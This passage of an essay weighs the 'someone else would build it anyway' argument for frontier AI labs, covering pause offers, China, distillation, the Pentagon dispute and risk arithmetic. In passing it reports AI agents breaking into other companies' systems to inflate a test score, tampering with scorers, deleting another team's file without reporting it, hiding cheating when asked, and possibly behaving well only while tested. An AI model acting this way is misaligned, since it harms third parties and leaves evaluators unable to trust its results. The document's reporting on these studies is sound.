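Google DeepMind's version is looser than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company calls certain precautions recommendations for the industry collectively, because they protect society much less if only some developers take them. It says its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Under this wording, other companies' failure to act could be enough reason not to adopt the protocols, whereas OpenAI has to point to a particular rival's dangerous model before it relaxes anything.

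All these provisions are public, which is unusual. Tear-gas manufacturers, for example, don't publish the conditions under which they would become less careful. Publishing these conditions lets outsiders check whether a company kept to them, at least where it discloses the relevant facts.

### Offers to slow down if others do

A firm in an assurance game would stop if it knew that the others would. Hassabis took that position at Davos in January 2026. When asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, he said he thought he would. This condition is very demanding, because a single company or country that kept going would leave it unmet.

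In June two of Anthropic's leaders, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. Quartz reported that they worried AI systems would soon be able to design their own successors. Anthropic asked for the option to pause but did not commit to using it. The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

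That summer OpenAI did slow down on its own for a while. Its models had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company disclosed the pause in August and expected its new safeguards to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent.

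Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So for a short time, a company that had built its reputation on restraint was the rival that would supposedly make restraint futile. Nick Moës, who runs the think tank The Future Society, makes the usual argument in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He warns that if OpenAI keeps slowing down while others don't, it risks being "replaced by Anthropic", and that a pause has to cover the whole industry.

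Pachocki's approach required less agreement beforehand, since a company could slow down before the others had signed anything. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he said that no company had solved the problems of alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

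Amodei called for slower development in an essay on 12 September, and Altman and Musk later endorsed it. On 30 November Anthropic took two steps that did not depend on its rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and this period could grow. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

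These steps go beyond what the appendix to Anthropic's policy requires, since Anthropic plainly has competitors. They also show that "no company can slow down alone" is too strong. A company can evidently slow down for two weeks, and how much longer it can do so depends on its rivals and its finances.

### China as the replacement

The argument has a national form, in which the United States is the participant and China the replacement. Amodei gave a version of it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He also fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI, so his is the lesser-harm version of the argument.

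On 6 December 2026, Anthropic's CEO said the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that includes China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he put the chances of Chinese agreement at "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. The pause would also have to be verifiable, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

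This offer is more precise than Hassabis's because it names the party that has to agree and requires some means of checking. But Amodei doesn't expect anyone to accept it, and he considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Under this slowdown, democracies would introduce controls, including export restrictions that hold China back, while the Chinese government would limit its own developers because AI threatens the Communist Party's power.

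Export restrictions are a way to lower the replacement rate. At Davos in January, Amodei argued that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. Someone who says he continues only because of a rival should welcome anything that slows the rival down, and Amodei's position on chips has been consistent with that.

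Companies sometimes want the national form of the argument to justify more than it does. It is a reason for the United States to have capable AI developers, but if Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with China. Each company therefore needs a further argument for its own existence.

### Why employees join and leave

Employees face the same choice with less power. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's character, wrote publicly that he didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined anyway because he thought he could do useful work there. This is the added-benefit version of the argument, though he doesn't have much confidence in Anthropic's larger bet.

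Some staff have relied on Anthropic's promises. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early employees and investors the impression that it would not push the frontier forward. It advises people considering joining to treat Anthropic as a normal AI company in a race. If these accounts are right, some people took their jobs because of a lesser-harm argument whose terms later changed.

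Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic. He evidently still thought frontier work was worth doing, but at a different company. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He described the race as a very risky gamble and said that even if one company wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. Companies cite the same competitive pressure as a reason to stay in the race.

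Others have stayed at AI companies and asked for the race to slow. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reported that he compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival required companies to coordinate.

80,000 Hours, the careers adviser that once defended banking jobs with the replacement argument, calls the choice complicated in its guide to working at leading AI companies. It thinks such a job may be the best option for some readers, especially in safety, security or policy, but it is much warier of roles that mainly make models more capable, because they could do a great deal of harm. It judges the job by what the worker would do there and doesn't assume that a replacement would have done it anyway, which fits its general retreat from the argument.

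### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The original Manhattan Project, from which Altman borrowed his phrase, also began with fear of a rival. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, hated the idea of an atomic bomb. He worked on one because German scientists might be building theirs, and he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, early in 1944. (He later decided that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler anyway.)

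Towards the end of that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He no longer had a reason to take part, so he asked to leave, and was gone by the end of December. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later. His departure probably made no difference to the date, but he had justified his work by the German threat, not by the claim that someone else would do it.

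Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he tried to explain why the other scientists had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. The scientists wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. Others had found a new justification, that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan.

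## Do the argument's conditions hold for frontier AI?

Rotblat stopped working on the bomb when he learned that the rival he feared had given up. AI developers can't expect similar news, since their rivals are plainly still at work. But the replacement argument also requires that those rivals be able to take over the participant's work, and that they be there whatever the participant does. The lesser-harm version requires that they be less careful as well.

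The argument applies differently to two kinds of harm from frontier AI. Fraud and hacking done with an AI model's help grow with the amount of use, so the replacement rate applies to them much as it does to tear gas. If one company stayed out and its closest rival was six months behind, the rival's models would enable nearly all of the same fraud over a decade. A catastrophe that killed everyone would happen only once, and whether it happens depends on who builds the dangerous system, when, and with what precautions. A six-month delay might be long enough to work out how to prevent it.

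### Who could take over?

A larger group of developers follows OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) measured their lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a proprietary model had first reached each open model's score on an index for comparing models over time.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gaps longer.

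Other measurements also put the gap at months rather than years. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider for hacking, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open model was six or seven months behind the leading proprietary ones. Followers may therefore catch up sooner on general tests than in some of the skills that worry people most.

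If Anthropic closed, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google the same day, and many could manage with less capable models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two recent Chinese models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. For harms that grow with use, the replacement rate for a single leading company is probably close to 1.

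Progress at the frontier would take longer to replace. Suppose OpenAI needed two months to match whatever Anthropic would have built next. By the earlier formula for delays, the average replacement rate over two years would be 1 − 2/24, or 92 percent. If all three leaders stopped and the followers needed 93 days to reach their level, the rate would be 87 percent. The 87 percent figure is almost certainly too high, because it assumes the followers would then advance as fast as the leaders had.

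### Where the chips would go

Frontier developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and manufacturers can't produce many more at short notice. Rivals could still expand if Anthropic closed, because the owners of the data centres it rents would look for new tenants, and its competitors would be the obvious ones. Many of its engineers would probably join those competitors too. The company would resemble the boat owner who leaves fishing and sells his share of the quota, so that the total catch stays the same. To reduce the total amount of frontier development, it would have to keep its chips and use them for something else, such as safety research.

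Chinese developers can't take over that capacity as easily, because the United States restricts their access to advanced chips. It announced further limits on 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A company also needs chips to run a model for its customers, so a Chinese developer whose model is almost as good may still be unable to serve nearly as many people. Chip limits therefore make China a weaker replacement than its models' test scores suggest. This applies much less to open-weight models, because foreign companies can run them on their own machines.

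### Do developers create their own replacements?

AI developers have had much more influence on who their competitors are than oil companies have. An oil field in Norway exists whether or not a company in Texas shuts its wells.

Altman proposed OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two of OpenAI's most senior people, left and started their own companies in 2024 and 2025. Several of these founders wanted to be more careful than the company they had left, but each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about. Some of the founders might have built AI companies anyway, but OpenAI gave them experience, reputations and colleagues to recruit.

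Releases spur competitors too. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to build its own chatbot, which it announced the following February. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model of the same type, 130 days later. Competitors learned from o1 that the approach worked, and this alone was valuable to anyone deciding where to spend a large budget.

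Leaders also supply their followers with training material, because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. In an investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records and found that distillation had spread from universities to industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it.

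People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's government wants tighter controls and the developers want credit for their work. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on it too much would depend on other people's breakthroughs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies borrow too, with prominent developers now building products on Chinese open models.

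A company whose model others distil is therefore a little like Britain in the F-35 programme, since its rivals use what it makes, but several companies make such models. If Anthropic closed, developers in Shanghai could train on answers from OpenAI's models, as they did in this project. If every leading company stopped, the followers would lose the models they distil. So Premise 1 of the replacement argument, that others would do the same anyway, is much more plausible for each leading company than for all of them together.

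### Would the progress have come anyway?

Developers reply that they didn't cause the race. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and anyone with enough chips could build on it. Anthropic can also point out that it held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI started the chatbot boom a few months later anyway.

That episode shows that one company's restraint may delay progress only briefly. But it is weaker evidence that progress was inevitable, because the company that went ahead, OpenAI, was another participant with the same excuse.

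Researchers who think the leaders matter more point out that a few people produced several of the breakthroughs by pursuing ideas that were unpopular at the time. In an online debate about Anthropic in 2025, one participant asked how the field would have developed if Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, had not pursued it. Another thought that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, advanced AI might arrive five to ten years later. These are guesses. A third participant, who had given up work on AI capabilities about ten years earlier, said they had no idea how much difference that had made.

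Release dates can't show whether DeepSeek's researchers copied OpenAI quickly or were already working on the idea. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model only two months after o1-preview, which is consistent with either explanation. An outsider would need laboratory records from before OpenAI's announcement to tell which is right. Without them, the developers' reply is credible about the general direction of AI but unproven about its speed, and speed is what matters if researchers need time to make the technology safe.

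### Are the rivals less careful?

The security company Gray Swan has tested how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the tests covered 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

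| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google, Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If cheating were the only harm that mattered, Anthropic's case under the lesser-harm version would depend on which models replaced its own. If Anthropic closed, and OpenAI took 80 percent of its business and Google's best model took the rest, the average cheating rate would fall from 4.1 to 2.2 percent, so closing would do some good. If OpenAI instead took 60 percent, Google 30 percent, and open-weight models with a cheating rate of 30 percent took the remaining 10 percent, the average would rise to 5.9 percent, and the open-weight models would account for about half of that. On these figures the argument is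 stronger for OpenAI, since every possible replacement scored worse.

The margins of error are wide, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Models from the same company also differ as much as models from different companies. Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Google made both the model that cheated in 8 percent of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8 percent. The company that is most careful now may therefore not be the most careful a few months later.

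The ranking also depends on the harm. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to trick a model into helping with biological weapons succeeded 2.9 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

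Other testers' findings about the leaders are less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five frontier models all cheated on hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute. Most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online in another British test. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, four months before an OpenAI model got the best score for not cheating.

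The lesser-harm version depends most on things these tests don't measure. They show how today's models behave on set tasks, but developers fear a catastrophe caused by a more capable model, which might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The tests also can't show whether a company protects its models from theft or whether its managers would delay a profitable release.

Experts have tried to fill that gap by rating whole companies. In December 2025, a panel assembled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the others a D or D−. The panel relied heavily on what companies publish about themselves, which favours those that publish a lot. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. If these grades are fair, the leaders are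 more careful than their followers in many ways, but nobody has shown that they are careful enough to build such AI safely.

### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

Anthropic's refusal of a Pentagon demand in 2026 tested all these conditions at once. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for autonomous killing in war or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates that follow, from a court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude as soon as practical,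 and within 180 days.

Willing replacements were immediately available. Musk's xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard earlier that week. On the night of 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

Altman said the deal respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons much like Anthropic's, but the contract language OpenAI published was looser. It allowed use for all lawful purposes and excluded autonomous weapons only where law or official policy already required human control. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

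Moving the work took far longer than signing the contract. In June, more than three months after the refusal, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 25 September an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, which let it *continue* to remove Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Some of the delay may have been legal rather than technical. In August, a California judge in a parallel case had blocked the government's wider measures against Anthropic. The judge left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish the company for saying no (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

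The replacement rate was high, the delay was at least several months, and the replacements accepted weaker terms, roughly as a defender of the lesser-harm version would have predicted. But it is hard to say how much harm followed. Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has used another company's model for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, or that it would have used Claude for either. For ordinary work, the effect depends on which model replaced Claude. By Gray Swan's measure, an office that switched from Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra would get an agent that cheats less, while one that switched to Grok 4.7 would get one that cheats about twelve times as often.

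The case is a problem for the idea that a careful company protects people by staying in the market. Anthropic's two prohibitions restrained the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon accepted them, and once it objected, it could turn to other companies. Boris Johnson's claim about Britain's influence on Saudi Arabia had the same weakness. If Anthropic had given in, it would have kept the contract but would no longer have been the more careful supplier on the points in dispute. Its refusal may still have had some influence, since OpenAI might not have sought written limits if Anthropic hadn't made them a public issue.

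### Fifteen percent or thirty

In the 2025 debate about Anthropic, one participant tried to apply the lesser-harm version of the argument to catastrophic risk. If someone at the company thinks the chance of disaster is 15 percent if Anthropic is first to build AI that surpasses humans, and 30 percent if another company is, that person might reasonably want Anthropic to win, even though a 15 percent chance is horrifying.

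The difference of 15 percentage points overstates what joining the race achieves, because the careful company may not win it. Let *q* be the chance that it comes first if it takes part. Taking part may also speed up the race, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Let *a* be the resulting extra risk, in percentage points. The total risk is then

15*q* + 30(1 − *q*) + *a* = 30 − 15*q* + *a*

If the company stays out, the risk is 30 percent. Taking part therefore reduces the risk only if *a* is less than 15*q*.

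| Chance that the careful company wins | Risk before counting the speed-up | Speed-up that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15 points |
| 1/2 | 22.5% | 7.5 points |
| 1/3 | 25% | 5 points |
| 1/10 | 28.5% | 1.5 points |

Nobody knows how to measure *a*, but it helps to express it as time. Suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning then does more harm than good if its participation brings the dangerous system forward by more than two and a half years, which would be a lot for one company among several. If its chance is one in ten, the threshold falls to nine months. An engineer deciding whether to help found a new company is probably closer to the one-in-ten case than an engineer deciding whether to join a market leader.

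Defenders would add that the careful company makes its rivals safer by publishing research or influencing the law. If this lowers the risk from a rival's system from 30 to 27 percent, a company with a one-in-three chance of winning brings the total risk down to 23 percent. The benefit disappears if the race adds 7 percentage points of risk.

Another participant in the debate raised a more damaging objection, which is that the calculation assumes the others stop once somebody has won. If they don't, the world has to survive both systems. Suppose the careful company builds first, with a 15 percent risk, and a rival later builds its own with an independent risk of 30 percent. The chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5 percent, so the careful company has raised the risk from 30 to 40.5 percent. To make up for the danger it adds, it would have to use its lead to bring the rival's risk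 below about 18 percent. The person who proposed the example accepted that being first would not give a company a permanent monopoly. The hope is that the first company shapes how people use the technology and what governments demand of everyone else.

### The critics

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns for stronger controls on AI, thinks people should stop working to make Anthropic's models more capable. He argues that nobody at the company has a credible technical plan for controlling a system smarter than its makers, and that no other safety-critical profession would go ahead on the hope of solving such a problem in time. Anthropic's leaders largely agree that the danger is real, but answer that if Anthropic left, its competitors would go ahead on the same hope, with fewer people working to solve the problem.

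Samin also doubts that Anthropic uses its influence as promised. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier developers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained publicly that it could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations and endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Samin found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic stays at the frontier to win good rules. The record is mixed, since Anthropic endorsed California's safety law three months later. But anyone who justifies taking part by the influence it brings has to count the times the company used that influence against regulation.

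Other critics reject the calculation itself. One said he would still ask someone to stop killing him and his friends, even if that person argued that a different killer would be worse. A defender of the company answered that a murder victim who is left alone stays alive, whereas people threatened by AI may still die because of another developer. The critic replied that if several people plan to murder Bob, that doesn't entitle anyone to murder him in a slightly less reliable way.

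In Tadros's variant of Jim and the captives, the victim gains nothing, which supports the critic to a point. But the defender's claim is closer to Williams's original case, in which the captives have reason to want Jim to accept. If Anthropic's participation lowered everybody's risk from 30 to 25 percent, the people at risk would have a reason to want it. They might still object that the company had never asked them and that, unlike Jim, it had helped create the situation it was offering to improve.

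The critic also made an argument that even consequentialists can accept. People calculate badly when the stakes are high and they have something to gain, so a firm rule against racing to build something that could kill everyone may lead to better results than case-by-case estimates of 15 and 30 percent. A general who assumes that war is inevitable, he said, will never take responsibility for starting one. Defenders replied that this shifts the disagreement to which rules have the best results, and that if only conscientious companies follow a rule, only the less conscientious ones will keep building the technology.

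In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it matters little who wins, because any group that builds superhuman AI with methods like today's will lose control of it, however good its intentions. On their view, the risks in the example would rise from 15 and 30 percent to perhaps 98 and 99, and the care that companies now take would barely reduce them. The lesser-harm version would then fail because the replacement would be hardly any worse. One company's withdrawal would save nobody either, so they want an international treaty that stops everyone.

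Few people inside the companies are so pessimistic, but many of the companies' critics agree about the remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

Supporters of a joint halt think the replacement argument is wrong to compare only a world in which Anthropic builds frontier AI with one in which everyone except Anthropic does, because this leaves out the world in which nobody does. A single company can't choose that outcome, but it can make it more or less likely. Suppose the risk is 30 percent without a working agreement and 5 percent with one. Suppose also that taking part would cut the risk to 27 percent, given the company's one-in-three chance of winning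 and the 2 percentage points of risk it adds by speeding up the race. The company would then reduce the risk more by staying out and campaigning for an agreement if this raised the chance of one by more than 12 percentage points.

Participants reply that they can build AI and call for slower development at the same time, as Amodei and others now do, and that governments listen to companies that build the technology. Critics answer that a company would alarm the public more by closing a business worth billions because its product might kill everyone than by making any statement while still selling it. Nobody has tried this, so neither side has evidence. Most defenders of the argument also think that China would not agree to slow down or would cheat. However, frontier training depends on large data centres full of scarce chips, which inspectors could find more easily than a hidden stock of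 tear gas.

A halt by the American leaders alone would be a much smaller undertaking, and its value depends on how much the followers rely on them. If the followers would advance just as fast by themselves, the halt might delay progress by little more than 93 days, the lag Raschka found for Moonshot. If they depend on the leaders for ideas and training material, the delay could be the five to ten years that the participant in the debate hoped for. Every open-weight release for which Raschka gives a figure was at least 64 days behind when it came out. That lag is consistent with either possibility, since a follower with fewer chips would trail the leaders even if it never copied them.
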